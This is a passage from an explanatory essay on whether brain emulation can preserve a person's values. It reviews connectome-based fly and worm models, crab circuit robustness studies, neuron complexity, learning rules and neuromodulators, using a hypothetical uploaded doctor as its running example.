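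Andregg is right that emulation comes in degrees, and the roadmap describes eleven levels of it. But his reply doesn't answer the objection about the script, which is about how much of the fly's behaviour comes from the brain model at all. The same objection would apply to a very detailed brain model that only chose between "groom", "feed" and "walk".

Scrambling the wiring tests whether the fly's behaviour depends on its connectome, and replacing the brain with a script tests whether the behaviour is complicated enough to need one. Eon's fly would probably pass the first test for feeding, given what happened when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the same network in 2024, but it would probably fail the second. This is why the same brain model provides good evidence in Shiu's paper and weak evidence in Eon's video. Shiu and colleagues asked which of thousands of neurons would matter, and a three-line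 script can't be used to answer that question.

(The launch post, which Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* quotes, credited the 2024 model with 95 percent accuracy. That matches its score on the 106 cell types but not its overall score of 91 percent.)

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body in *The digital sphinx*, showing that a realistic walk proves little.

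The brain was a model of all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. Brunton and colleagues set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses in the worm's connectome. Their model neurons had smoothly varying activity instead of spikes, because most of this worm's neurons don't spike. The body was a physical simulation of a fly, with 42 motors in its six legs and 148 sensor readings of the positions and movements of its legs and body.

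The fly's sensors had no natural place to connect to a worm, so Brunton and colleagues mixed the readings at random and sent them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what each neuron normally detects. They never adjusted this random mixture, the worm's synapses or the properties of its cells.

They trained only the last stage, an artificial neural network called a decoder, which converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. They used deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error, gradually making rewarded actions more likely. They rewarded the decoder for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies.

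The result walked much like a fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between the legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons to control its legs than a worm has neurons in total. The worm's simulated neurons were rhythmically active because signals from the moving legs kept driving them. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. They think a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's, since all the learning took place in the decoder.

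*The digital sphinx* didn't test whether the worm's connectome contributed to the walking. The reviewers, whose reports eLife published alongside the paper in August 2026, found the demonstration striking but wanted better controls. One review asked the team to try shuffling the connectome, replacing it with a random network, and using some other simple system that changes over time. The connectome would clearly be irrelevant if all of these produced equally good walking, but it would be contributing something if the worm's real wiring worked better.

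That second result has a possible explanation. Two reviewers noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring may contain circuits that help produce rhythm. One of them doubted that the model was meaningless, since fly walking also seems to depend on simple rhythm-generating circuits, and suspected that the worm would be much worse at something like visual navigation. The sphinx therefore shows that a trained decoder can produce realistic walking from an unsuitable brain, but it is unknown whether it could do the same for every behaviour.

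Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, had the same worry about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might walk, and that Eon hadn't published enough to show whether its fly was more accurate than a random network. The article says Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, but Eon's own post describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, the walking comes mainly from parts outside the brain model.

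One reviewer also asked what Brunton and colleagues could have done if they hadn't known from the start that their model was bad. If they had put a fly's brain in the middle and connected the senses correctly, could they have told from the trained model whether it was meaningful?

The builders of an upload would be in that position. Suppose a company simulates the doctor's brain but doesn't know how its activity controls her speech, so it trains a decoder on recordings of her talking. The upload may then sound exactly like her only because the decoder has learned how she talks. If the decoder were flexible enough, even a simulation of somebody else's brain might pass the medical ethics quiz. When the company proposes editing a thousand copies, nobody could tell from the voice whether the upload's answer came from the simulated brain or from the decoder's prediction of what she would say.

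Shiu's experiments suggest a better test than listening to the upload. Researchers can switch off a neuron in the model, predict what will change, and then switch off the matching neuron in the animal to check the prediction. A worm brain in a fly body fails this test because its neurons have no counterparts in a fly. Researchers couldn't ethically switch off thousands of the doctor's neurons, but they could compare how the doctor and the upload respond to smaller interventions, such as a drug.

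### The male fly connectome and Doom

On 3 September 2026, an international consortium published a connectome that removes one of the limitations of Eon's fly. It includes the brain and nerve cord of an adult male fly, joined through an intact neck, so modelers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) reports that the connectome contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human work to reconstruct.

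Because researchers already had a map of a female brain, they could compare the two sexes. Just under 5 percent of the neurons in the male brain are either found only in males or differ between the sexes. These neurons make so many connections that 12 percent of the neurons in the male brain show some difference in wiring. They are concentrated in regions used to make decisions and control behaviour, while males and females mostly share the same sensory and motor neurons.

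The percentage of neurons a model gets right can be a misleading way to judge it. A male and a female fly may see and smell the same thing but respond differently because of a small group of neurons between the senses and the muscles. A model with errors in that group could respond to sugar and groom its antennae perfectly but court the wrong flies.

Within days, programmers had connected the male connectome to video games, robots and a Bitcoin trading account. In a version of the shooting game Doom, each frame stimulates the fly's sensory neurons, and the resulting activity works the controls. The developer, Alex Wormuth, says in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) that damage in the game stimulates two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. Another developer, Jessica Paquette, connected the connectome to Super Mario 64, and her video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping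 into walls.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these projects and concluded that most of those whose code he could find don't form a complete loop from sensation through the connectome to movement. The developer of a fly that plays Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time with music, said that it was overtrained on one track and couldn't play others. The fly hardly used its visual input. Other developers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, as Brunton and colleagues had done deliberately, or let training change the connectome's own connections. Mineault enjoyed these projects but thought the connectome was irrelevant to them.

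The Beat Saber fly is a simple example of a system that passes its ordinary test for the wrong reason. Anyone who watched it play only that track would think it could play the game.

Attempts to rely more on the connectome have run into problems. Downes (2026), in *I Made a Real Fly Brain Play Pong. It Didn’t Learn*, describes an enthusiast's simulated fly that played the simple tennis game Pong without improving. The enthusiast concluded that wiring that evolved for one set of tasks won't automatically work for another. Downes suggests that real flies may not be able to learn Pong either, in which case the failure is weak evidence about the model's quality.

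*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a more informative failure. An unnamed hobbyist used the male connectome to drive a small walking machine with a webcam for eyes, giving all 166,700 neurons the properties from Shiu's model. Signals from the eyes died out after the first few stages, and the neurons that carry visual information deeper into the brain barely fired, whatever was in front of the camera. In a living fly, the cells in those early stages pass signals on continuously through smooth changes in voltage rather than spikes, so a model made entirely of spiking neurons can't reproduce them.

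To get around this, the hobbyist used ordinary software to calculate the motion in the camera image and fed the result directly to the fly's motion-detecting neurons. From there the real wiring worked quite well. Motion in one direction made a steering neuron on the left fire 26 times a second and its partner on the right fire only twice a second. An approaching object strongly activated the neurons that make a fly escape.

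The simulation also failed in about 410 cells in the regions that process smells, including the mushroom body, where flies store learned associations with odours. Almost any stimulus made these cells fire 400 times a second without stopping, because simple integrate-and-fire neurons don't slow down after sustained firing. These are one hobbyist's measurements, and better settings might fix the problem. Still, the same simple neurons that worked for escape and steering failed in the part of the fly's brain most involved in learning.

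Researchers have started running the kind of control the eLife reviewers wanted. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an October preprint compared networks based on the male connectome with rewired versions in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. The real wiring did better on two artificial cognitive tasks. Another study found no consistent advantage on a different kind of task. But these experiments test whether fly wiring is a useful design for artificial networks, and it could be useful for new tasks without preserving anything the fly wanted.

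### From reflexes to learned values

At this level of detail, the evidence supports copying the wiring. MN9 responded to sugar with the real connections but almost never with shuffled ones, and the real connections also allowed Shiu and colleagues to discover something new about taste. But most of the successes involve reflexes, and there are several reasons not to expect human values to be as easy to reproduce.

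The first is that the experiments could not show whether Shiu's model copied a particular fly. The fly that supplied the connectome was dead, so Shiu and colleagues tested the model against other flies. This worked because flies have very similar brains. Mineault notes that the same wiring patterns recur from fly to fly and largely determine what the circuits do, whereas in the mammalian cortex, learning has much more influence on what circuits do.

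An upload of the doctor would face a harder test, because it would have to predict her behaviour better than it predicts her colleagues'. In the roadmap's terms, the fly results are progress towards a species generic emulation, but the safety argument depends on an individual one.

The tested behaviours are also simple and mostly innate. Sugar on the mouthparts makes a fly move its proboscis through a fairly short chain of neurons, without prior learning. The doctor's views about consent developed over decades of conversations, mistakes and patients. If those experiences changed her brain partly by altering the number and arrangement of her synapses, a connectome would record some of that change. But a model that multiplies every synapse by the same constant discards any differences in strength between individual synapses, as well as any differences between cells.

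A fly's closest equivalent to a value may be how much it wants food, and the model is limited here too. Flies extend the proboscis to sugar when they are hungry, and Shiu and colleagues had earlier found that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the neurons they connect to. The experimenters set the activity of the model's sugar-sensing neurons, so in effect they decided how hungry it was, and the wiring determined how it responded.

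Flies could still provide a better test, because they can learn. Researchers could teach one fly to avoid a smell and another to approach it, scan both brains, and see whether models built from the two connectomes make opposite choices. They could then test the models on smells that neither fly had encountered. Success would show that a wiring diagram can preserve an individual's learned preference well enough for a model to apply it to new smells. None of the fly models described here has done this.

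## Must synapse strengths, cell properties and learning rules be copied?

Shiu's fly model gives every neuron the same properties, bases the strength of each connection only on its number of synapses, and never changes with experience. Each of these simplifications could cause errors in a human upload. Much of what biologists know about the effects of synapse strengths and cell properties comes from studies of a small circuit that moves the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

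### Many circuits, one rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles of the stomach. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern in which three kinds of neuron (PD, LP and PY) fire bursts of spikes in turn. In a lobster, each cycle takes about a second and a half.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set the parts of this circuit to get the rhythm. They built a simplified model with three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero up to a strength that practically dictates the voltage of the receiving neuron. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different mixtures of ion channels. They simulated every combination, which came to

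5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 4 million of these, or 20 percent, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They used recordings from 99 lobsters to work out the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. All 15 features were normal in 452,516 of the model circuits.

These circuits had surprisingly little else in common. Every combination of the model neurons could produce a normal rhythm with some set of synapses, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The team also picked a circuit with a medium-speed rhythm and found a group of 633 circuits within 10 percent of it on all 15 features. Even within this group, most of the synapses varied over their full range.

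However, 98 percent of the circuits failed the strict test, and the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak in nearly all the successful ones. Prinz and colleagues also show five circuits with identical synapses and different neurons. One produced a proper rhythm. In the others, two of the neurons fell silent, the bursts became irregular, PY skipped every second cycle, or LP and PY fired in the wrong order. The synapses and cells must suit each other, so a modeler who knows the synapses perfectly can still get the wrong behaviour by guessing the cells' properties.

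Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a large collection of simulations can show how real circuits are built. Simulations alone can't, because animals might use only a small part of the range that works in a model. But measurements of real animals agree with the simulations. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the quantities that matter to this circuit vary two- to sixfold between individuals. She concludes that each animal has found its own way of producing movements that are good enough.

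A crab can digest its food with synapses several times stronger than its neighbour's, but all these circuits are alike only in the conditions under which researchers compared them. An upload might therefore tolerate errors of the same size in those conditions but not in others.

### When matching circuits come apart

A circuit has far more adjustable parts than its output has measurable features, so many different circuits must give the same output. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls the hidden differences between such circuits "cryptic" and notes that disturbing the circuits can reveal them. Changing the temperature is a good way to disturb a crab's circuits, because it changes the speed of every chemical process in the animal, but by different amounts.

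In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Tang, Taylor and colleagues removed the ganglion from each of 32 crabs and warmed it in steps. From 7 to 23°C, roughly the range these crabs meet in the sea, the circuits behaved almost identically across crabs. The rhythm became about four times faster, but each neuron kept its place in the cycle. Above 23°C, the circuits differed more and more from crab to crab. Some kept a healthy rhythm up to 31°C. In one crab, the LP neuron worked only some of the time at 27°C, and the rhythm stopped at 31°C but returned when the ganglion cooled.

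Another part of the experiment resembles the problem of testing an upload even more closely. Before the operation, Tang and colleagues had kept the crabs in cold, medium or warm water for at least three weeks. Between 11 and 23°C, the researchers could hardly tell the three groups' circuits apart. The crabs' history had changed their circuits in a way that became clear only at higher temperatures, where the circuits from crabs kept in cold water were less regular than those from crabs kept in warm water.

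Acidity has a similar effect. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018), in *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, bathed the ganglia of 15 crabs in salt water ranging from strongly acid (pH 5.5) to strongly alkaline (pH 10.4). The rhythm mostly survived between pH 6.1 and 8.8. At the extremes, many circuits carried on, but others weakened or fell silent. Strong acid disrupted the rhythms of two of the crabs in similar ways, but in strong alkali one kept a vigorous rhythm while the other's became slow and weak. Circuits that respond alike to one kind of stress may therefore respond differently to another.

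Extreme conditions could also trigger activity as well as disrupt it. The ganglion has a second, slower rhythm that is often silent after dissection. In 10 of the 15 crabs, something like it appeared when the water became alkaline enough.

Combined stresses are harder still to predict from ordinary results. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024) warmed the circuits in acid, normal and alkaline water (*Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*). They saw few obvious differences until the temperature was close to the point of failure, but the circuits in acid or alkaline water failed sooner. Haddad and Marder found that the chemical signals reaching the ganglion also changed the temperature at which it failed, and that this too varied considerably between crabs (*Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*).

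The modelling study *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* suggests how a difference can stay hidden. It added temperature to the circuit from Prinz's study and found that different electrical currents can do the same job at different temperatures. Removing one current may therefore have little effect in the cold and a large effect in the heat. Someone who tested the model only in the cold could reasonably conclude that the current was unimportant and leave it out.

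These experiments are the clearest biological example of systems that match on ordinary tests but behave differently under other conditions. They are directly relevant to an upload whose builders adjust any synapse and cell values they haven't measured until the activity looks right. The builders would be choosing one of hundreds of thousands of circuits that pass that test, with no reason to expect it to match the doctor's.

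But the crab stomach circuits are only limited evidence about how an emulated doctor would make moral decisions. The circuits differ most when they are close to failing, which in a human probably corresponds to a high fever rather than a difficult question about consent. At temperatures crabs normally encounter, the circuits coped well even though the speed of their rhythm changed fourfold. An upload might similarly cope with situations that are unusual but not extreme.

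Crabs, though, have lived with changing temperatures for millions of years, and a crab whose stomach stopped working on a warm day would leave fewer descendants. Neither evolution nor upbringing has prepared anyone's brain for questions about editing copies of itself, which is a reason not to rely on similar robustness there. A circuit fitted by a modeler is even less likely to work in new conditions, since fitting selects only for the conditions in the data.

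*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that, in a model of the pyloric circuit, changing the synapses does less damage than changing the cells' ion channels. If human brains are similar, this would be a problem for anyone who plans to work from a connectome, which records synapses but not ion channels. Whether they are similar is unknown. A circuit of a few cells that generate their own rhythm probably depends on its ion channels more than the cortex does.

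### Same wiring, different activity

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, worked out how much a modeler could predict with a perfect map of the connections, including their strengths, but no knowledge of how the individual neurons respond.

The researchers couldn't check their answers on a real brain, because nobody knows all of its properties, so they used an artificial network, called the teacher, instead. They gave a second network, the student, exactly the same connections as the teacher, but not the teacher's gains and biases. A neuron's gain is how steeply it responds to input, and its bias shifts how much input it needs before it responds. They tested whether training the student to match some of the teacher's behaviour would make the rest of the student's behaviour match too.

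*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* found that knowing a network's wiring and task was often not enough to predict its activity. In a talk on the work, Beiran explained that two networks can have the same connections and perform the same task with different internal activity.

A tiny example shows why. Suppose two neurons feed an output, and their gains are g₁ and g₂. If they receive inputs x₁ and x₂, the output is

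y = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂.

Both gains are 1 in the teacher, but training has set them to 1.6 and 0.4 in the student. As long as the two neurons receive the same input x, both networks produce 2x, and their outputs will stay the same however much they practice the task. In a new situation where only the first neuron receives input, an input of 1 produces an output of 1 in the teacher and 1.6 in the student.

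Recording the first neuron would have prevented this. Its activity shows that its gain is 1, and the second gain must then also be 1 for the model to perform the task, so the modeler doesn't need to record the second neuron. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found something similar in large networks, where training the student to match a small number of the teacher's neurons let it predict the others well above chance. The networks they tested included two with wiring from real flies, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks which way an adult is facing. Without the teacher's wiring, a student trained on the same kind of sample could not predict the remaining neurons.

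The number of neurons a modeler must record depends on the dimensionality of the network's activity, not on the network's size. Dimensionality is roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce the activity. If the activity of a million neurons is always a combination of ten patterns, a small sample of neurons reveals all ten. The theory also identifies which neurons would be most useful to record.

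This is among the more hopeful results for emulation, because nobody will record every neuron in a human brain and it suggests that they may not need to. However, the student and the teacher were the same kind of network, so the student could in principle match the teacher perfectly, whereas a real neuron may differ from its model by more than a gain and a bias. The result also depends on what the brain is doing during the recording. In the tiny example, we could not have learned the second neuron's gain by recording it while its input was always zero. Similarly, if the doctor's brain uses patterns of activity in a moral crisis that it rarely uses on the wards, recordings from ordinary shifts might not determine how her neurons behave in a crisis.

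Sometimes the wiring and the task are enough to predict neural activity. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained a model with a fly's wiring to detect motion, and the training determined the unknown properties of its cells. Eon connected this visual model to its fly. The model's predictions about individual neurons agreed with measurements from 26 studies, although the team had not trained it on recordings of those neurons. They argue that the method is more likely to work when each neuron connects to few others, as is normal in brains. It also helps that they knew what task the circuit performs, whereas nobody can specify the task of a doctor's conscience except by listing her judgments.

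### How complicated is one neuron?

The models discussed so far treat a neuron as a single unit with a few adjustable numbers. A large neuron in the human cortex has thousands of synapses spread over a tree of branches, and inputs that arrive together on one branch can affect the neuron differently than the same inputs scattered across the tree.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured this complexity by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, one of the main types of cell in the cortex. The networks had to predict the simulated neuron's output to the millisecond from the spikes arriving at its synapses. They needed five to eight layers to do this well.

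Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, proteins at synapses that pass current only if a signal arrives while that part of the cell is already active. This makes a branch especially sensitive to inputs that arrive together. When the team removed these receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

The study counts against using the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no branches. Replacing the doctor's cortical cells with such neurons would discard behavior that takes a fairly large network to reproduce. But the result doesn't directly measure how much detail an upload needs. The original neuron was a simulation, and the rest of the brain may not use everything a neuron can do. A network with many layers is also only one way to describe a cell, and may not be the most compact.

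The imitation also worked well on input patterns quite unlike those it was trained on. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to replace a neuron with a substitute that needs less computation. But the team could generate as many training examples as they liked from their simulation, which nobody could do with a living person's brain.

### Fast thought and membrane proteins

A connectome shows where the synapses are but not which receptors they contain. Davidad thinks this is the most likely reason his own uploading plan would fail.

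Davidad argues that fast thought depends only on membranes and synapses, but in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* he calls it an unwarranted leap to conclude that a map of their shapes is enough. A membrane is mostly a fatty film, and the proteins embedded in it turn the arriving neurotransmitter into an electrical signal, shape and end the spike, and release neurotransmitter at the other end of the cell. He expects that many of these proteins are similar enough to treat as the same, but that at least dozens of kinds behave differently. If so, an upload would need the density of each kind all over the surface of every neuron.

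He puts the chance that neuronal membrane proteins will be a blocker at about 70 percent, a personal estimate that he didn't derive from any calculation.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested that the brain may have only a few hundred types of neuron, each of which behaves in much the same way at every synapse, and that a computer could recognise a neuron's type from its shape. That would make emulation easier. Davidad doubts it because he thinks learning stores much of what a person remembers in the relative numbers of receptors at different synapses, which would vary between two cells of the same type. Even so, the size of a synapse might reveal how many receptors it has.

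The answer could greatly change the cost of scanning a brain. To see the proteins, technicians would have to swell the brain tissue to many times its size, attach fluorescent labels, and photograph it through an enormous number of microscopes. Davidad estimated that the microscopes alone would cost about $120 billion for one human brain. If shape is enough, X-rays from particle accelerators could do the scan for about $3 billion, though another participant's calculation gave a very different figure. Researchers would still first have to label proteins in samples from every brain region to learn how shape relates to protein density.

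A builder with a limited budget will be tempted to copy only shape. One reader of the conversation asked how anybody could know which details are safe to merge, such as whether NMDA receptors can be treated as AMPA receptors, which are simpler and faster. The pyramidal neuron study suggests that this shortcut would be a bad one, but few others have had a comparable test.

The speed argument covers only fast thought, and slower reflection may depend on plasticity. This objection is easy to overstate, because people can do a lot with their existing synapses. One reader gave the example of imagining an upside-down purple tree. Most people have never thought about one, but they can immediately answer questions about it by combining things they already know. The doctor's first reaction to the company's proposal is probably similar, because she recognises parts of the case even though she has never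 considered it before.

Longer reflection might be possible too if it can be broken into short steps. An upload that couldn't form memories might write down each step and hand the notes to a fresh copy of itself. Davidad mentions factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard problems can be solved through many short pieces of thinking, but he is very uncertain whether it is true. It seems more plausible for a proof than for a moral decision, because a person who considers a decision over several nights may come to feel differently about an option, and feelings are hard to record in notes.

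### Memories that form slowly or hide inside cells

Experience can change a preference through processes far slower than a spike. An animal that eats an unfamiliar food and becomes ill several hours later may avoid that food from then on. This learning, called conditioned taste aversion, is hard to explain with any plasticity rule that depends on spikes milliseconds apart, because the neurons that responded to the taste stopped firing long before the nausea started.

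In neurons of the insular cortex, a region that processes taste, a new flavour triggers two chemical changes after 15 to 30 minutes. One lasts until about three hours after the meal and the other until about eight. Adaikkan and Rosenblum proposed in 2015 that these changes could mark the cells that responded to the taste, so that a later signal of illness affects those cells.

A laboratory could easily miss this if its technicians characterised each neuron by stimulating it and recording its response over the next few seconds. Two neurons that look identical might react differently to the same signal because one was active during a meal five hours earlier, and the technicians would probably treat the difference as noise. An upload built from their measurements might remember the meal and describe the illness accurately, but still enjoy the food.

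Taste aversion is a crude preference, and people can learn from delayed consequences without any such mechanism. If the doctor hears in the evening that a decision she made that morning hurt a patient, she can recall the decision and regret it, so we can't infer from taste aversion that her ethics depend on chemical timers in the insular cortex. But taste aversion is a clear case of an animal coming to dislike something through a process that a model of fast signals would leave out, and there may be other such processes that nobody has looked for.

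Some learning may not involve synapses. When the worm *C. elegans* resets its temperature preference through changes inside a neuron, a scan of its connections could look the same before and after.

A few scientists, including Randy Gallistel, David Glanzman and Sam Gershman, have argued that brains also store important memories inside the cell, for example through lasting changes in which genes are active in its nucleus. Most neuroscientists think that human memory depends mainly on synapses. Even if they are right, the nucleus could still matter to an upload. Leaving out a process that contributes 5 percent of a person's learning would introduce a systematic error, because it would be missing from every cell, even if the process is a minor detail in a theory of memory.

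*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about the physical basis of memory. About 70 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses. There was no consensus on which specific features matter, or at what scale. The typical respondent thought there was about a 40 percent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough, in principle, to create an emulation of it.

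The two answers are consistent, because someone can be confident that memories are stored in synapses without being confident that a scan will capture whatever makes one synapse stronger than another. The survey measured only opinions, mainly about memory. A person's values probably depend on memories, but they also depend on how the brain uses those memories and on the rules by which it forms new ones. A dead brain still contains the results of learning, but the learning rules may be much harder to read from it.

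### An upload that cannot learn

If builders copy the doctor's synapses but have no learning rules for them, they might leave the synapses fixed. According to the organiser of the conversation, davidad has compared the likely result to Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M. Surgeons removed much of his hippocampi in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, and for the next 55 years he formed almost no new lasting memories of events. He could still hold a conversation and remember much of his earlier life.

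A frozen upload would be more impaired than H.M. in one way, since it could learn nothing, while he could still learn new physical skills because other parts of his brain remained plastic. But unlike H.M., the upload would have intact hippocampi with which to recall the doctor's past. This may affect her judgment, since the patients with hippocampal damage whom McCormick and colleagues studied were less willing than other people to sacrifice one person for several.

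The frozen upload's stored preferences can't drift, which makes it attractive to anyone worried about safety. If it would refuse the edit today, it will refuse tomorrow under the same conditions. But it meets every argument for the first time, so the company could present its proposal in a hundred different ways without the upload growing suspicious of the repeated attempts. A person who has refused something several times usually finds it easier to refuse again, partly because they remember their reasons and partly because they have noticed that someone keeps asking.

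### An upload that learns by the wrong rule

Alternatively, the builders can let the synapses change, using either their best guess at the learning rule or a substitute they have trained. Such an upload can start out identical to the doctor and later develop into a different person.

A simple model shows what kind of mistake matters. Let w be the upload's trust in edited copies, from 0 (it thinks they have been badly damaged) to 1 (it thinks they are fine). Each day it works with an edited copy, and the experience r is either good (1) or bad (0). Its trust then moves a little towards that day's experience:

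w_new = w + α(r − w),

where α is the learning rate. Suppose that half the days are good, that the doctor would start with a trust of 0.2, and that her learning rate is 0.02. One upload has a rate of 0.024 for everything, so it learns 20 percent too fast. Another has the correct rate for bad days and learns 20 percent too fast only from good ones. On average, their trust changes like this:

| Time | Doctor | Upload that learns too fast from everything | Upload that learns too fast from good days |
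|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After 30 days | 0.336 | 0.355 | 0.368 |
| After 180 days | 0.492 | 0.496 | 0.539 |
| Eventually | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.545 |

The upload that learns too fast from everything changes its view faster than the doctor at first, but ends up agreeing with her, because both are moving towards the true proportion of good days. The other upload gives good days extra weight, so it settles on a more favourable view of the copies than the evidence supports, or at least than she would have reached.

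After a month, both uploads have drifted from the doctor by similar amounts, so someone who looked only at the size of the drift might worry about them equally.

A real brain has many learning rules, which differ between regions and types of synapse, so a guess at them could contain many errors of both kinds. The model also assumes that the upload can't influence what happens to it. In practice, an upload that trusted the copies slightly more would probably work with them more often, listen to them more, and spend less time with people who distrusted them. A small error in the learning rule would then change the upload's experiences as well as the lessons it drew from them.

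The operators could limit the drift by periodically restoring the upload to its original state. Restoring it every night would prevent it from retaining anything it learned beyond that day, but waiting six months would give it time to learn the wrong opinion. They couldn't keep only what the doctor would have learned and erase the rest, because they would need the learning rule they don't have to tell the two apart.

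## Must neuromodulators be copied?

The upload that learned too fast from good days had a fixed learning rate. In a living brain the rate changes from hour to hour, and neuromodulators are one of the main reasons. They also change how strongly neurons respond to each other. A builder who copied every synapse correctly but not the neuromodulators could therefore get a brain that reacts and learns differently from the doctor's.

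### Chemicals that spread

A signal at an ordinary synapse stays between two neurons and ends within milliseconds. Neurons often release neuromodulators outside synapses, and the molecules drift through the fluid between cells until they meet a matching receptor. This process, called volume transmission, can carry a signal several thousandths of a millimetre, often to neurons that have no synapse with the sender, as Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) explain in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*.

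Fast signalling mostly uses ionotropic receptors, which are channels that open when a molecule binds, changing the cell's voltage at once. Neuromodulators mostly use metabotropic receptors, which have no channel. When a molecule binds to one, the receptor activates a protein inside the cell, which sets off a cascade of reactions. The cascade might close some of the cell's potassium channels, so that the same input produces more spikes. It might also change how much a synapse strengthens after a given pattern of spikes, or switch genes on and off.

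The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) writes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that these receptors have almost arbitrary effects over almost any timescale. He thinks that anyone building a brain up from its cells would have to find out by experiment what the cascades do in every neuron that has such receptors.

A connectome doesn't normally show these receptors, or how much serotonin surrounded them when the person died. Recordings from living brains can't yet supply this information, because researchers can track neuromodulators in only a few places at a time.

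The exact levels of neuromodulators may matter less than the cellular machinery that releases and responds to them. If the builders knew which of the doctor's cells release and respond to each chemical, but not its level at the moment of the scan, they could start the upload at typical levels. Its own cells would then push those levels towards wherever hers normally settle. People wake from a general anaesthetic with their characters intact, so a brain can recover from a large chemical disturbance. But if the builders got the machinery wrong, the levels would settle in the wrong place and stay there. Starting at typical levels would also lose any long-lasting change that a cascade had made inside a cell.

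Byrnes gives an example of how hard the machinery can be to work out. During breastfeeding, the oxytocin neurons in a mother's hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst releases oxytocin into her blood, which makes her milk flow. Physiologists could not see what synchronised the cells, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions connected them. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng, whose group worked on the problem, says it took about twenty years to get from the right questions to an explanation. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals spread to neighbouring cells.

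A model built only from the connections between these cells would have had no mechanism for producing the bursts. The physiologists knew what they had to explain, because anyone can observe that milk comes in pulses. But if a similar mechanism synchronises cells that affect trust or guilt, the upload's builders might not know that anything was missing.

Byrnes concludes that builders will have to understand what the parts of a brain are for before they can copy it. Someone who knows what the oxytocin neurons do can replace all their chemistry with a rule that releases a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling, which would probably be good enough for milk release. For anything closer to a value, how well such a rule works depends on how well the builder knows when it applies.

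### What the worm's wiring misses

The best evidence on how much a connectome leaves out comes from the worm *C. elegans*. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, bred worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when they are active. They held each worm still, stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded which others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They found a reliable response in 1,310 of them, or 6 percent.

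They then simulated the same experiment on the connectome. They set the strength of each connection from its number of synapses, estimated from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and let signals travel along indirect routes as well as direct ones. Pairs with stronger predicted responses did tend to respond more, but the simulation predicted the size of the responses very poorly. Its R², the usual measure of fit, was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than predicting the same average response for every pair.

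Wrong guesses about the synapses explain only part of this. Randi and colleagues also fitted the synapses' strengths and signs to their measurements, without adding any connections. The match improved but was still poor.

To see whether signals outside synapses were responsible, they repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that neurons need to release neuropeptides and monoamines (such as serotonin and dopamine) normally. The mutants had fewer functional connections than normal worms, and their activity fitted the wiring somewhat better. For example, the neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in mutants, and all three have receptors for the neuropeptides that RID makes.

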